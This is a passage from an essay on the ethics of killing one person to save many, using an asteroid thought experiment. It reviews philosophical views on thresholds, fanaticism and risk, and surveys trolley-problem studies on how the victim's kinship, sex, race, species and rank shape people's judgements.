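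Crisp uses the philosopher C. I. Lewis's test of judging an outcome by imagining yourself going through all the experiences in it. If life continues, there will be a vast number of experiences. Crisp cites an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill of one quadrillion future people, which they call conservative, and animals far outnumber people. He says he wouldn't be eager to live through them all.

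Crisp also suggests that no amount of good could make up for some kinds of pain. His example is a choice between immediate extinction and an hour of torture by electric shock followed by a period of pleasure. He thinks it is not unreasonable to hold that nothing could make up for the hour. If that is right, the best outcome would be for the asteroid to hit, since some people will certainly suffer such hours if humanity survives. He concludes only that extinction might be good and that philosophers should study the question more.

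The Mises Institute's *Anti-life Ethics* objects that Crisp judges human life from outside, as if he were God regretting the creation, and that human beings should not do this. The objection is too broad, because it would also apply to Parfit, who weighs the whole of human history from outside.

A better reply to the torture example is that if no later good could make up for an hour of torture, every survivor of such torture would have been better off dying beforehand, however well the rest of their life went. Some survivors might agree, but it is hard to believe all would. Lewis's test has a weakness too, because it puts into one life the pain that billions of separate people would bear. Parfit noted that most of us think the same amount of suffering is less bad when more people share it.

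Crisp's doubt still matters to the surgeon, who must be confident about the future before using it to justify a killing. Saving 8 billion people who want to live is a much safer justification.

### How lay people rank the outcomes

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested Parfit's prediction. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that immediately kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. The study used 80 per cent instead of 99 to make it more plausible that humanity could recover. In nearly every group, a large majority ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. These participants then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying, or between 80 and 100 per cent dying. The table shows the share who chose the second, as Parfit would have.

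| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on preventing extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further information | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
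| Survivors' descendants have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people, at least when they get no prompting. Schubert and colleagues think participants focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long term. The sterility and zebra versions, which they designed to weaken that focus, raised the share who agreed with Parfit, although the rise for sterility in the American sample could have been due to chance. The happy-future version had the largest effect, so participants seem to share Crisp's belief that the quality of the future matters, even if few would share his doubts about deflecting the asteroid.

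The last column includes only 71 volunteers, recruited through the effective altruism newsletter and groups concerned with extinction. Many of them had probably met Parfit's argument before. None of these questions was about killing someone to prevent extinction, so the answers can't show whether the loss of later generations would make people more willing to let the surgeon operate.

### Do future people count towards the threshold?

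If every future person counts as much as a living one, a quadrillion future people make the stakes for Earth about 125,000 times as large. This matters when few people are left, but not when saving the 8 billion people alive is already enough to justify the killing.

Suppose that everyone on Earth has already died, that the asteroid is heading for a station that holds the last 500 people apart from those on the interceptor, and that the surgeon may kill only if at least 1,000 lives are at stake. If only living people count, the surgeon must let humanity end. On the total view, the possible descendants of the 500 raise the stakes far above the threshold. On the average view, the answer depends on whether those descendants would live better than the average person in history. Scheffler's account adds to what each of the 500 stands to lose, but its defenders would have to say whether it adds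 enough to double the stakes. Someone who shares Crisp's doubts would need to know more before counting the descendants.

Threshold deontologists have a reason that consequentialists lack for leaving future people out of the count. Johnson defended thresholds by arguing that the surgeon must respect everyone the choice affects, but it is hard to see how the surgeon could fail to respect people who will never exist. Brennan's threshold counts only losses above a certain size, and people who never exist lose nothing.

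But leaving future people out entirely would go too far. Parfit pointed out that large policies change who is born, so a policy that ruins the distant future may be worse for nobody in particular, yet it still seems wrong. A threshold deontologist could say that future people give us strong reasons to choose one policy over another, but not strong enough to justify killing anyone. That seems consistent, but it gives an uncomfortable answer about the last 500.

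### A one-in-a-million chance

Now suppose that even if the crew recover, they have only one chance in a million of stopping the asteroid before it hits Earth. The expected number of lives saved is then:

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000

A threshold of 1,000 expected lives would allow the surgeon to kill the passenger for a one-in-a-million chance of saving the Earth, even though in 999,999 cases out of a million the passenger would die and the Earth would be destroyed anyway. A chance of one in 8 million would just meet the threshold, as would a chance of about one in a trillion if a quadrillion future people also count.

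Many people would reject this because the passenger's death would almost certainly not save the Earth. Nagel's condition that the reasons for breaking a constraint be "extremely certain" also rules it out. Fewer than half the participants in the missile experiments would kill one person for a 1 per cent chance of saving 500. A practical objection is that no surgeon can tell a chance of one in a million from one in a hundred million, although the first would permit the killing and the second would forbid it.

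Philosophers call the general problem fanaticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains that a theory is fanatical if it ranks any chance of a large enough good, however small the chance, above any certain good. Anyone who multiplies the number of lives by the probability of saving them, and puts no limit on that number, has to accept this. Suppose a stranger radios the interceptor to say that killing the passenger will save a trillion trillion people in another galaxy. The surgeon can't be certain that this is false, and a chance of one in a billion trillion would make the expected number of lives saved 1,000.

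A simple solution is to ignore chances below some threshold, such as one in 100,000, but the result then depends on how the surgeon describes the possibilities. A crew's one-in-50,000 chance of success is above the threshold. If the surgeon divides it into ten equally likely ways to succeed, though, each has a one-in-500,000 chance and the surgeon could ignore them all. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists this among the problems with ignoring the improbable, along with insensitivity to probability and to value.

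Ignoring small chances can also be disastrous when many people do it. Suppose there are a million interceptors, each with its own dying crew, healthy passenger and one-in-a-million chance of success. If every surgeon ignores the chance, the Earth is lost. If every surgeon kills the passenger, a million people are killed, but there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one crew succeeds. That is about 5,000 expected lives saved for each person killed. A threshold deontologist who would kill one person to save 5,000 for certain can't easily dismiss the plan, although each killing looks pointless on its own.

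### When the surgeon isn't sure that the act is a killing

Absolutists don't face this problem, since they would refuse to kill even if success were certain. But they face a different one when it is unclear whether an act would break the constraint. Suppose the passenger has collapsed and the surgeon is 92 per cent sure that the passenger is dead. Removing the organs would then have an 8 per cent chance of killing the passenger.

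Michael Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that absolutists have three possible answers and that all three fail. If they forbid any act with the slightest chance of killing an innocent person, they forbid almost everything, including driving a car. If they forbid only acts that are certain to kill one, the ban never applies in practice, because almost nothing is certain. They could also forbid acts whose risk is above some level, such as 10 per cent, which would let the surgeon operate.

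Frank Jackson and Michael Smith showed in 2006 what goes wrong with a fixed level of risk. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop each skier only by shooting them. You believe that you may shoot a skier who is doing this on purpose but never one who is doing it innocently. If each skier has probability p of being innocent, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one is innocent is

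1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p²

With p at 8 per cent, this comes to about 15 per cent. If the limit is 10 per cent, you may shoot either skier but not both. If you judge each shot separately to avoid this result, you may kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one bullet that passes through both.

Some defenders reply that the limit should apply to the risk for each person, not to the total. Huemer answers with a soldier who can end a just war in several ways, each of which would save many times more lives than it would end. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian. Or he can let a computer choose one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants, and destroy it with a nuclear missile, so that each inhabitant's risk is only 10 per cent. Under a limit of 10 per cent per person, the soldier must not shoot the brother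 but may destroy the city.

Huemer's own solution is to give up absolutism and weigh each risk by its probability. If killing someone is as bad as letting 1,000 people die, an 8 per cent risk of killing someone is as bad as letting 80 die. The surgeon who is 92 per cent sure that the passenger is dead could then operate to save the station but not to save the crew alone, which is a sensible result. But if the surgeon weighs the chance of saving people in the same way, a one-in-a-million chance of saving the Earth is enough to justify killing someone for certain.

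### Putting a cap on the value of saving lives

In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Chad Lee-Stronach sets four conditions for a satisfactory absolutist theory. It should give a verdict on every act, allow some small risks of wrongdoing, forbid some acts that are not certain to be wrong, and give the same verdict whether we describe a set of acts one at a time or together. He proves that no theory can meet all four conditions if it forbids acts solely for their own risk, without comparing them with the alternatives. Theories that compare acts can meet all four if they follow one of two rules.

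One rule is to rank acts by how wrong they are likely to be and use the good they do only to break ties. It would forbid the surgeon to save the Earth if doing so added even a one-in-a-billion risk of wrongly killing someone. That is about as fanatical as killing someone for a tiny chance of saving the Earth.

The other rule caps the value of saving lives, so that each extra life adds less than the one before. Suppose saving n lives has a value of 100n/(n + 1,000), which never reaches 100, and killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. The surgeon may then risk killing an innocent person only if the probability of doing so, multiplied by 1,000, is less than the value of the lives saved.

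| Lives saved for certain | Value | Highest permitted risk of killing the one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.5 | about 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| 1 million | 99.9 | about 10% |
| 8 billion | almost 100 | almost 10% |

No number of lives could justify a certain killing here, since the cost is ten times the cap, but the surgeon can still take ordinary risks. A threshold deontologist can use the same formula with a lower cost. If killing someone has a cost of 50 and the cap stays at 100, the surgeon may kill to save more than 1,000 lives for certain, but a one-in-a-million chance of saving the Earth is worth only 0.0001. No chance below 50 per cent, the cost divided by the cap, could justify the killing. That seems too strict when the whole Earth is in danger. A higher cap would let smaller chances justify it, but the threshold deontologist would have to defend a minimum chance as well as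 a minimum number of lives, and Ellis's objection that such lines are arbitrary would apply to both.

The cap also has odd results when the number of lives is very large. Under this formula, saving a million people for certain is better than a 99.8 per cent chance of saving 8 billion.

Alexander Pruss (2022), in *Another thought on consequentializing*, raises a different problem for attempts to turn constraints into weights. He first supposes that breaking a constraint is worse than a million deaths and that there is no cap. Then a 1 per cent chance of breaking a constraint is worse than 10,000 deaths, which he finds very implausible. Because a critic might deny that the badness of deaths simply adds up, he gives a second case. A bomb has a 1 per cent chance of killing a million people, and you can disarm it only by doing something that has a separate 1 per cent chance of breaking a constraint.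 Pruss thinks you should disarm it. The formula forbids this when killing has a weight of 1,000, because a 1 per cent risk of killing then counts for 10 and a 1 per cent chance of saving a million people counts for about 1. Any absolutist who uses a cap will get the same result, since the weight of killing has to be higher than the cap.

Lee-Stronach defends the cap by arguing that the value of doing good depends partly on not doing wrong to achieve it. If you torture a child to make others happy, their happiness does little or nothing to justify your act. This argument is persuasive when the benefit is happiness but less so when it is 8 billion lives, since those people lose as much by dying whether or not the surgeon would have to do wrong to save them.

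### Endangering the one without intending the death

Pruss explains his verdict on the bomb by arguing that someone who knowingly kills an innocent person sets their will against that person's life, while someone who accepts a small risk of doing so does not. Pruss (2022) tests this idea on the footbridge case in *Probabilistic trolleys*. Pushing the bystander seems permissible if they have a 99 per cent chance of being unhurt and a 1 per cent chance of dying, and the five people down the track will certainly die unless someone pushes the bystander.

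But suppose the same thing happens repeatedly, with the same bystander and five new people on the track each time, until the bystander dies. On average this takes 100 pushes, so about 500 people survive for one death. Most people would say that pushing someone to a certain death to save 500 is wrong, and the series of pushes seems no better.

Pruss considers choosing a different bystander each time, so that nobody bears the whole risk. He rejects this because it amounts to a lottery that one of the bystanders will almost certainly lose. We could just as well draw one of 500 names at the start and push that person every time, which is hardly different from pushing whoever happened to be there.

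Pruss suggests two other solutions. Perhaps pushing someone to a certain death is permissible after all, because the agent intends only that the body absorb the trolley's energy. Or perhaps such a push is wrong when it saves five people but permissible when it saves 500. On this second view, intentionally killing an innocent person is wrong however many people it would save, but endangering someone's life, even fatally, becomes permissible when it would save enough people. He points out that someone can accept this without being a threshold deontologist about killing.

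This would allow the pilot to push the asteroid onto the capsule when the stakes are high. It would also allow the surgeon to take one kidney from the unwilling passenger, at a small risk of death, if that would somehow save the Earth. Taking all the organs is harder to classify, because the surgeon could claim to intend only to remove them. If that defence works, Pruss's ban on intentional killing doesn't protect the passenger when the stakes are high. If it fails because removing someone's heart is too close to killing them, Pruss needs to explain why the same isn't true of pushing someone under a trolley that is certain to kill them.

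## How do people's judgements change with who the victims are?

The passenger in all of these calculations is a stranger, and so are the victims in most experiments. According to *The moral psychology of raceless genderless strangers*, psychologists looking for universal patterns in moral judgement have typically ignored the identities of the people in their dilemmas, although how hard people find it to divert a trolley depends on whether a cousin or a stranger is on the side track.

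In experiments by several research teams, the victims' species and whether they were family changed people's answers a great deal, while their sex and race had smaller or less certain effects. Nearly all of these experiments put 100 lives or fewer at stake, so they are a poor guide to what people would think if the asteroid were heading for a city.

People also have views about which facts ought to count. In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) asked 238 Californian students what someone should consider when deciding whether to harm a person for a greater good. Sixty-two per cent thought the victim's age should count, and 54 per cent thought closeness to the victim should. Only 20 per cent thought sex should count. Thirteen per cent thought race or nationality should, hardly more than the 8 per cent who thought the victim's birthday should.

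### Family, children and partners

In *An empirical study of moral intuitions*, Petrinovich, O'Neill and Jorgensen (1993) gave university students a questionnaire based on two dilemmas. The victims' species, support for Nazism and kinship influenced the answers most. The number of individuals had less influence, and whether the participant had to act or do nothing had only a weak influence. In *A preliminary cross-cultural study of moral intuitions*, O'Neill (1998) found that the same features were important to students in Taiwan.

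Bleske-Rechek, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *Evolution and the Trolley Problem*, measured the effect of kinship more directly. They asked 652 people at a farmers' market in an American suburb to each read one of 32 versions of the switch case and answer as quickly as possible. The versions differed only in the person on the side track, who could be male or female, aged 2, 20, 45 or 70, and a stranger or a relative.

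| The one on the side track | Share who would flip the switch |
| --- | --- |
| Stranger | 77% |
| Cousin, great-aunt or great-uncle | 52% |
| Half-sibling, grandparent, aunt, uncle, niece or nephew | 47% |
| Parent, child or sibling | 34% |

The victim's age also mattered, but only when the victim was very young. Averaged over strangers and relatives, 34 per cent would flip the switch onto a two-year-old, compared with 56 to 62 per cent for the three older ages. Men were more willing than women to flip the switch (62 per cent compared with 48 per cent).

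Bleske-Rechek and colleagues explain these results by natural selection, which would have favoured people who protected their relatives, the young and their own mates. The pattern fits this only roughly. A 20-year-old has far more chance of having children than a 70-year-old, yet the answers for the two ages didn't reliably differ. A half-sibling shares twice as many genes with the participant as a cousin does, but willingness to flip the switch fell by only about four points from cousins to half-siblings, compared with 26 points from strangers to cousins. Being family seems to count for more than the number of shared genes, as one would expect if people acted from affection or a sense of duty.

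For their second experiment, the same researchers recruited 956 students on a university's orientation day. This time the five people at risk were passengers on a trolley without brakes, and the student could pull a lever to send it safely into a sand pit, killing one person on the way. Everyone in the story was about the student's own age. Between 73 and 80 per cent would pull the lever when the one person was a stranger. When that person was the student's romantic partner, 50 per cent of single students would still pull it, but only 25 per cent of students in a relationship would. The single students had to imagine a partner, so part of the difference probably comes from having a real person in mind.

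If people thought about the pilot as they think about the switch, about a third would push the asteroid onto a parent, child or sibling to save the five in the module. This evidence applies less directly to the surgeon, because flipping a switch is the kind of killing that people accept most easily. But *Latent Fairness in Adults' Relationship-Based Moral Judgments* reports an experiment that used both the switch and the footbridge with five kinds of victim. In both cases people were least willing to sacrifice a relative and most willing to sacrifice a criminal, and they were less willing overall to push than to flip the switch. The two effects therefore seem to add together, and a surgeon whose own child was the passenger would presumably get even more sympathy for refusing.

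In that experiment's footbridge case, participants were more willing to harm someone they disliked than a stranger, but in the switch case they were more willing to sacrifice the stranger. This reversal is harder to explain. Perhaps the switch case gave them time to think about fairness, and so they guarded against their own dislike, but the comparison doesn't establish this.

A more general account is that people judge each sacrifice by how much they value the victim. *Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five?* describes studies in which participants rated many possible victims, from chimpanzees to their own mothers. The ratings were closely related to both whom participants would sacrifice and how quickly they decided.

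### Men and women

In *Intrasexual competition shapes men's anti-utilitarian moral decisions*, Bonnefon, Kaminski and Trémolière (2015) asked participants to choose between causing the death of three people of their own sex and causing the death of one person of the opposite sex. The four scenarios were a bank robbery in a large city, a rural community running out of medicine, an island running out of food, and a spaceship short of oxygen.

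*Sacrificing men to save women* (Shemanski, 2015) reports that men were much more likely than women to choose killing three men to save one woman, though about a third of women chose this too. Men were no longer willing to do so when the woman was over 50. In the spaceship setting, the only one for which the researchers recorded sexual orientation, homosexual men were less willing to kill the men. Bonnefon and colleagues infer that competition for partners influences men's answers. They also considered a norm of chivalry as an explanation, but doubted that it would exclude women over 50.

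The researchers didn't offer the reverse choice, between one person of the participant's own sex and three of the other, so we can't tell how many participants would have chosen the larger number of deaths whichever sex was outnumbered. This is a concern because a third of women would kill three women to spare one man, a proportion the researchers themselves found puzzling. A constraint against killing doesn't help to explain it, since the participant kills somebody in both options, as Foot's tram driver does.

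FeldmanHall, Dalgleish and colleagues (2016) used the footbridge case in *Moral Chivalry*. They asked 50 Americans whether they would push a man or a woman off the bridge, and 88 per cent chose the man. They then asked 152 other people how willing they would be to push, on a ten-point scale. Each person saw only one version, with a man, a woman or simply a "person" on the bridge. The average was 3.3 for the man, 3.0 for the woman and 4.3 for the "person". With about 50 people in each group, the gap between the man and the woman could easily be chance. Participants were most willing to push the person they knew nothing about, so experiments with anonymous victims may overstate people's readiness to sacrifice a specific person.

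The sex of the person sacrificed made no reliable difference in either the farmers' market or the orientation-day experiment. People evidently prefer to sacrifice a man when they must choose between a man and a woman who are otherwise alike, but the victim's sex matters little when they judge a single case.

That preference may have some effect on behaviour. FeldmanHall and colleagues gave 57 British volunteers £20 each, which they could spend on reducing electric shocks to another person, and promised to multiply whatever they kept by up to ten. Volunteers who watched videos of a man receiving the shocks kept £12.54 on average, while those who watched a woman kept £8.76. But the videos showed only one man and one woman, so the volunteers may have been responding to something about those two people other than their sex.

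In *Worth the Risk?*, Graso, Reynolds and Aquino (2023) studied harms much milder than death. In their first experiment, 160 Americans read about a workplace programme that reduced reports of mistreatment by 36 per cent but left either the men or the women offended and psychologically worse off. Support averaged 4.51 on a seven-point scale when men were harmed and 3.94 when women were. The difference came from female participants, who averaged 4.64 when men were harmed and 3.10 when women were, while male participants' support was almost the same in both cases.

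A second experiment, with 233 people and five programmes in areas such as pain relief and education, had a similar result. Each programme helped one sex and harmed the other, so female participants may have been trying to help other women rather than protect them from harm. Graso and colleagues removed this possibility in a third experiment, with 225 people, in which the programmes helped children, the sick or the elderly but harmed their carers. Both male and female participants accepted the harm more readily when the carers were men, but only by about a quarter of a point out of seven. This is weak evidence that many people would let the surgeon kill a male passenger but not a female one.

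### Race and nationality

Uhlmann and colleagues' students overwhelmingly called race irrelevant, but the researchers' next experiments suggested that it affects some people's answers. In the first, 88 students read about someone who throws a large man in front of a trolley to save 100 people trapped in a bus. For half the students, the man was called Chip Ellsworth III and the 100 people belonged to the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. For the other half, he was called Tyrone Payton and they belonged to the New York Philharmonic. The students then rated whether the act was justified and how far they agreed with general principles, such as never killing innocent people even for a better result.

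More liberal students were more willing to justify killing Chip than killing Tyrone, and they also agreed more with the general principles that would justify it. More conservative students made no reliable distinction. Because the race of the one and of the many changed together, liberals might have been protecting either Tyrone or the Harlem musicians. Uhlmann and colleagues therefore ran another version with 176 students and members of the public, varying only the victim's name. In this scenario, a lifeboat would sink unless the others threw out a man so badly injured that he would die anyway. Liberals again found it easier to justify sacrificing Chip. When asked whether they would have answered differently about a man of another race, 92 per cent of the members of the public said no.

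To test whether liberals held a considered view that black victims deserve extra protection, the researchers gave 38 students both trolley stories, one after the other. Liberals who read about Tyrone first tended to reject sacrificing him, and then rejected sacrificing Chip as well. Those who read about Chip first were more accepting of the sacrifice in both stories. All 38 students said that race should not count. They seem to have chosen a principle to suit the first case and then kept to it to be consistent.

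The experiments are ingenious, but the evidence is fragile. The samples are small, and in all three experiments the crucial difference between liberals and conservatives was barely statistically significant by the usual standard. The analysis of the 38 students also seems to count each of them twice, although their two answers were nearly identical. Nobody seems to have repeated the Chip and Tyrone experiments directly.

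The political pattern was reversed for nationality. Early in the Iraq war, 144 students read about a military attack whose planners foresaw but did not intend civilian deaths. Conservatives were more accepting when American forces killed Iraqi civilians than when Iraqi insurgents killed American ones, while liberals made no reliable distinction. The attackers changed along with the victims, so conservatives may have been supporting their own side's army, regardless of who died. In a final experiment, 92 students first unscrambled sentences containing either words such as "flag" and "loyal" or words such as "diversity" and "equal". The patriotic words raised approval of the attack that killed Iraqis from 3.59 to 4.17 out of seven, but the result was only borderline significant.

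These studies mostly vary who is sacrificed, but Swann and colleagues varied who is saved, in a case where the agent is also the victim. According to *The Role of Self-Sacrifice in Moral Dilemmas*, their Spanish participants approved of sacrificing one's own life to save other Spaniards, but approved less of doing so to save Americans. In later studies, people who saw more overlap between themselves and their group were more willing to die for it. The closest asteroid case is the pilot who could steer the asteroid into the interceptor, and the findings suggest that people would expect more of that pilot if the module held the pilot's own compatriots.

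### Rank and usefulness

The crew in the organ version are useful as well as numerous, because only they can fly the interceptor. Caviola, Schubert and Mogensen (2021), in *Should you save the more useful?*, studied how much weight people give to what someone can do for others. They note that the public usually says it should get very little. In one Australian survey, 87 per cent of respondents thought working and non-working people should have equal priority in healthcare. In another survey, only 21 per cent of the general public chose value to society as a criterion for allocating liver transplants.

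Caviola and colleagues suspected that people would judge a single emergency differently from a general policy. Their first experiment had 162 British participants, eight of whom failed attention checks. Some imagined that a volcano had erupted on an island and they had time to rescue only one of two men. Allen was a heart surgeon with a rare skill, and Bob was long-term unemployed. Others considered a government policy of rescuing people who contribute more to society, illustrated with a similar pair. On a seven-point scale, agreement averaged 5.28 for rescuing Allen and 3.80 for the policy.

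The difference held in seven further experiments, which brought the total to 2,310 participants. It remained when the same person made both decisions and when the rule covered only cases exactly like the emergency, but shrank when people considered the two proposals side by side. It also appeared in dilemmas about killing some people to save others. The researchers suggest that people may fear the bad effects of having such a rule, or may dislike making these trade-offs unless they have to.

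Both explanations matter for real asteroids because space agencies that agree in advance which populations to put at risk are setting a rule, rather than making a one-off decision as a surgeon or pilot does. If this finding carries over, the public would be more hostile to a published plan that favoured places with more "useful" inhabitants than to an official who made the same choice in an emergency.

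Military rank is another kind of social value. In *Trolley dilemma in the sky*, Christen, Narvaez and colleagues had 172 civilian students and 75 cadets at the United States Air Force Academy fly a simulated drone with a joystick. In the military version, a missile was already heading for five suspected terrorists when the participant received a message that they were friendly soldiers. The participant had ten seconds to redirect the missile to where it would kill one person. In the firefighting version, the missile carried water for a forest fire and five firefighters had appeared in its path. Both versions closely resemble the pilot's choice, since the participant can move an existing danger from five people to one. A control group chose only whether to photograph five people or one.

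The person who would be killed was first a peer, then a commander and finally a member of the participant's family. Participants became less willing to redirect the missile as the missions went on. Civilians were already less willing when the victim was the commander. The researchers had expected cadets to protect the commander even more, out of respect for authority, but cadets treated the commander and the peer about the same. Both groups were clearly less willing to kill a family member. Among civilians, this drop was much bigger in the military version than in the firefighting one, and the participants who did redirect the missile onto a relative took longer to decide.

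The order of the missions makes these results less secure. The peer always came first and the family member last, and even the cadets who were only taking photographs switched to the single person less often after the first mission, so repetition may explain some of the fall. The simulation also treated anyone who hadn't decided after ten seconds as refusing, so a participant who froze at the thought of killing a relative would be counted as having chosen not to.

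### Humans and other animals

*Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* (Kahane and Caviola, 2022) reports experiments in which people said how many lives would have to be saved to justify a killing, and whether any number would be enough. Most other researchers haven't asked this, so this research on species is useful here even though the asteroid case involves no animals.

In the main study, 918 participants imagined that a virus would kill 100 individuals unless scientists developed a vaccine, which they could do only by fatally infecting 10 healthy individuals of the same species. Each participant judged one species. On a scale from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right), with 4 as neutral, participants rated killing 10 humans 2.85 on average and killing 10 pigs 4.85. They then gave the smallest number of lives saved that would make it right to kill the 10, or said that no number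 would.

| Species | Say that no number would be enough | Average number required by the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 65% | 201 |
| Pandas | 34% | 64 |
| Dogs | 36% | 60 |
| Squirrels | 39% | 59 |
| Chimpanzees | 30% | 53 |
| Pigs | 25% | 51 |

Taken literally, the first row implies that nearly two-thirds of people would refuse to kill 10 humans no matter how many lives it saved. The other third would on average want about 20 lives saved for each person killed, so they would refuse to kill the passenger to save the crew alone but would do it to save the station.

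There are good reasons not to take it literally. In another of the experiments, participants answered short questions with no story about a vaccine. About 51 per cent said that it was right to kill 10 humans to save 100, and 46.5 per cent said that no number of humans would make it right. That leaves at most about 2.5 per cent who thought that 100 was too few but some larger number would be enough. By the participants' own account, raising the stakes from 100 lives to a million would change almost nobody's mind.

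This conflicts with what people say about actual catastrophes. Only 24 per cent of Nichols and Mallon's participants thought it wrong, all things considered, to push a man off a footbridge to stop a virus that would kill billions. Part of the gap may arise because the vaccine kills 10 people instead of one, and all 10 would otherwise have lived. It is also easy to say "never" when the number is unspecified, and many people who do so would probably reconsider if it were the population of the Earth.

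The differences between species are more reliable evidence, because every group faced the same question. Ratings for killing 10 pigs to save 100 were only a little above neutral, and a quarter of participants would not do it however many pigs it saved. Most people therefore don't seem to share a view that Robert Nozick had raised as a possibility, in which constraints protect people but animals may be sacrificed whenever that does more good. Kahane and Caviola conclude that people apply a constraint to animals too, but a weaker one. In a study of 603 Americans, the average rating for destroying 10 paintings or chairs to save 100 was 5.83, which suggests that people may apply a slight constraint even to objects.

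Kahane and Caviola tested 124 participants, using a statistical method that separates reluctance to harm the few from the wish to help the many. The reluctance was much weaker for animals than for humans, and the wish to help was about the same. This suggests that people do not care more about the 100 when they are animals.

The extra protection people give humans also doesn't depend only on intelligence or the capacity to suffer. Participants thought it worse to kill 10 severely cognitively impaired humans to save 100 others than to do the same to chimpanzees, even though the researchers described the humans as having lower cognitive capacities than the chimpanzees. They also thought it worse to sacrifice 10 patients in a permanent vegetative state than 10 puppies. These findings don't show whether belonging to the human species should matter this much.

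At Oxford, 208 students heard about a planned medical project that would subject 50 human infants or 50 young pigs to painful experiments to help thousands of the same species. They could give part of their £3 payment to a group that opposed the project. On average, they gave 52 pence when the victims were infants and 21 pence when they were pigs. The students didn't know the project was fictional.

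The widest evidence that people favour humans over animals comes from the Moral Machine website, where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should spare. Kahane and Caviola note that most people around the world overwhelmingly endorsed sacrificing animals to save human lives. The site also varied how many were in danger, but only within the small numbers that fit in a car or on a crossing.

### Does identity matter less when more lives are at stake?

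No experiment seems to have tested whether people would kill their own child, a stranger or a saboteur to save five people, then a thousand, then a million. The evidence on whether large stakes weaken the effect of the victim's identity is therefore limited and indirect.

Rosas and colleagues came close to testing whether the number of people saved changes the effect of who the victim is, but only for victims who would die anyway. Choosing such a victim raised approval by one of the study's three levels whether the killing saved five people or 100,000, so the larger number didn't cancel the effect. But each combination of victim and number came from a different story, so other differences between the stories may have affected approval. The result also may not apply when the victim is the agent's child, because that is a reason against the killing, while being doomed is a reason for it.

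Kahane and Caviola describe a study in which 224 adults and 249 children aged 6 to 10 chose between saving one human and saving 1, 2, 10 or 100 dogs. Sixty-one per cent of the adults saved the human even when it meant losing 100 dogs. Among the children, 35 per cent put a single dog ahead of the human, and 71 per cent did so for 100 dogs. The number of dogs affected the children's choices much more than the adults'. It is unclear how far this applies to killing, because Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, found that people's answers to dilemmas with identical outcomes changed strongly depending on whether the wording was about killing or saving.

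In Petrinovich and colleagues' ranking, kinship outweighed the number of individuals. This shows which feature mattered more across their dilemmas, but not whether a large enough number would have made kinship matter less. The liberals in Uhlmann and colleagues' study distinguished between Chip and Tyrone with 100 lives at stake, so a kill-save ratio of 1 to 100 evidently doesn't remove every effect of identity. But the researchers never varied the number of lives.

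The answers about species suggest how people might judge cases involving relatives. Moving from pigs to humans raised the average number that people required from 51 to 201, and raised the share who said that no number would be enough from 25 to 65 per cent. If kinship works in the same way, some people who refuse to sacrifice their child for five lives would do so to save the station or the city, while others would refuse at any number. Large stakes would then reduce, but not eliminate, the difference between people's willingness to sacrifice a stranger and their willingness to sacrifice their child.

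Suppose a parent counts their child's death as equal to the deaths of 500 strangers. The parent would not push the asteroid onto the child's capsule to save the five people in the module, but would do it to save the 1,000 on the station. Someone who would flip a switch to send the asteroid onto a stranger to save five would agree with the parent about the station and disagree only about the module. If everyone had a finite figure like this, the victim's identity would not change anyone's answer once 8 billion lives were at stake.

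This would be difficult to test with the Earth, because the many would not all be strangers. A parent who saves the child in the capsule would be letting almost everyone else they love die, perhaps including their other children. If parents chose to push the asteroid, nobody could tell whether they did so to save the 8 billion or the rest of their family. The station and the city are better tests, provided the story makes clear that the parent knows nobody there.

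## Should it matter who the victims are?

People who spare a relative or sacrifice a criminal may be responding to a good moral reason or only to a preference. One way to tell is to change one fact about the people on the spacecraft and ask what people who hold each view can say about the change.

### The agent's own child

Suppose the pilot's daughter is in the capsule and five strangers are in the module. Most people would let the pilot push the asteroid onto a stranger to save five others. What difference does it make that the person in the capsule is the pilot's child?

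Believers in special obligations think that parents owe their children a protection they owe nobody else, and not because the child is more valuable than other people. Bernard Williams made a related point about a man who can rescue either his wife or a stranger. Williams thought that if the man first has to work out whether morality lets him prefer his wife, he has "one thought too many".

The English philosopher William Godwin took the opposite view in 1793. He imagined a fire in which someone could save either an archbishop, whose books would benefit thousands, or a chambermaid. Godwin would have saved the archbishop even if the chambermaid had been his own wife or mother. On this view, the pilot could not justify the decision to the parents of the five.

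According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some consequentialists try to keep both impartiality and family ties by judging rules or character traits by their results, rather than single acts. Children probably do better when their parents love them more than they love strangers, and a parent with that character would refuse to push. These consequentialists can therefore approve of the refusal, or at least of the kind of person who refuses, though few parents would recognise this as their reason for refusing.

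Defenders of the duty to protect a child usually accept that it also has a limit. If the surgeon's daughter were one of the dying crew, the surgeon could give her the only dose of a drug and let a stranger die, but could not take the passenger's organs to save her. Being related to someone strengthens the case against killing them and the case for saving them, but it doesn't weaken anyone else's protection against being killed.

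Whether the duty still holds when a city or the Earth is in danger depends on how it combines with the constraint against killing. Suppose that a surgeon may kill a stranger once 1,000 lives are at stake, and that a parent may let up to 500 strangers die to save their child. The surgeon may then kill their own child once 1,500 lives are at stake if the two thresholds are added, or 500,000 if they are multiplied. In both cases, the surgeon may kill a stranger but not the child to save the station, and may kill either to save the city.

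If the asteroid threatens the whole Earth, parents who refuse would let about two billion other children die to spare their own. I find it hard to see how anyone could justify that to the other parents, and most of us would want someone else to make the decision. We might still not blame a parent who couldn't do it, but a parent can be excused and still have made the wrong choice.

### The person who caused the danger

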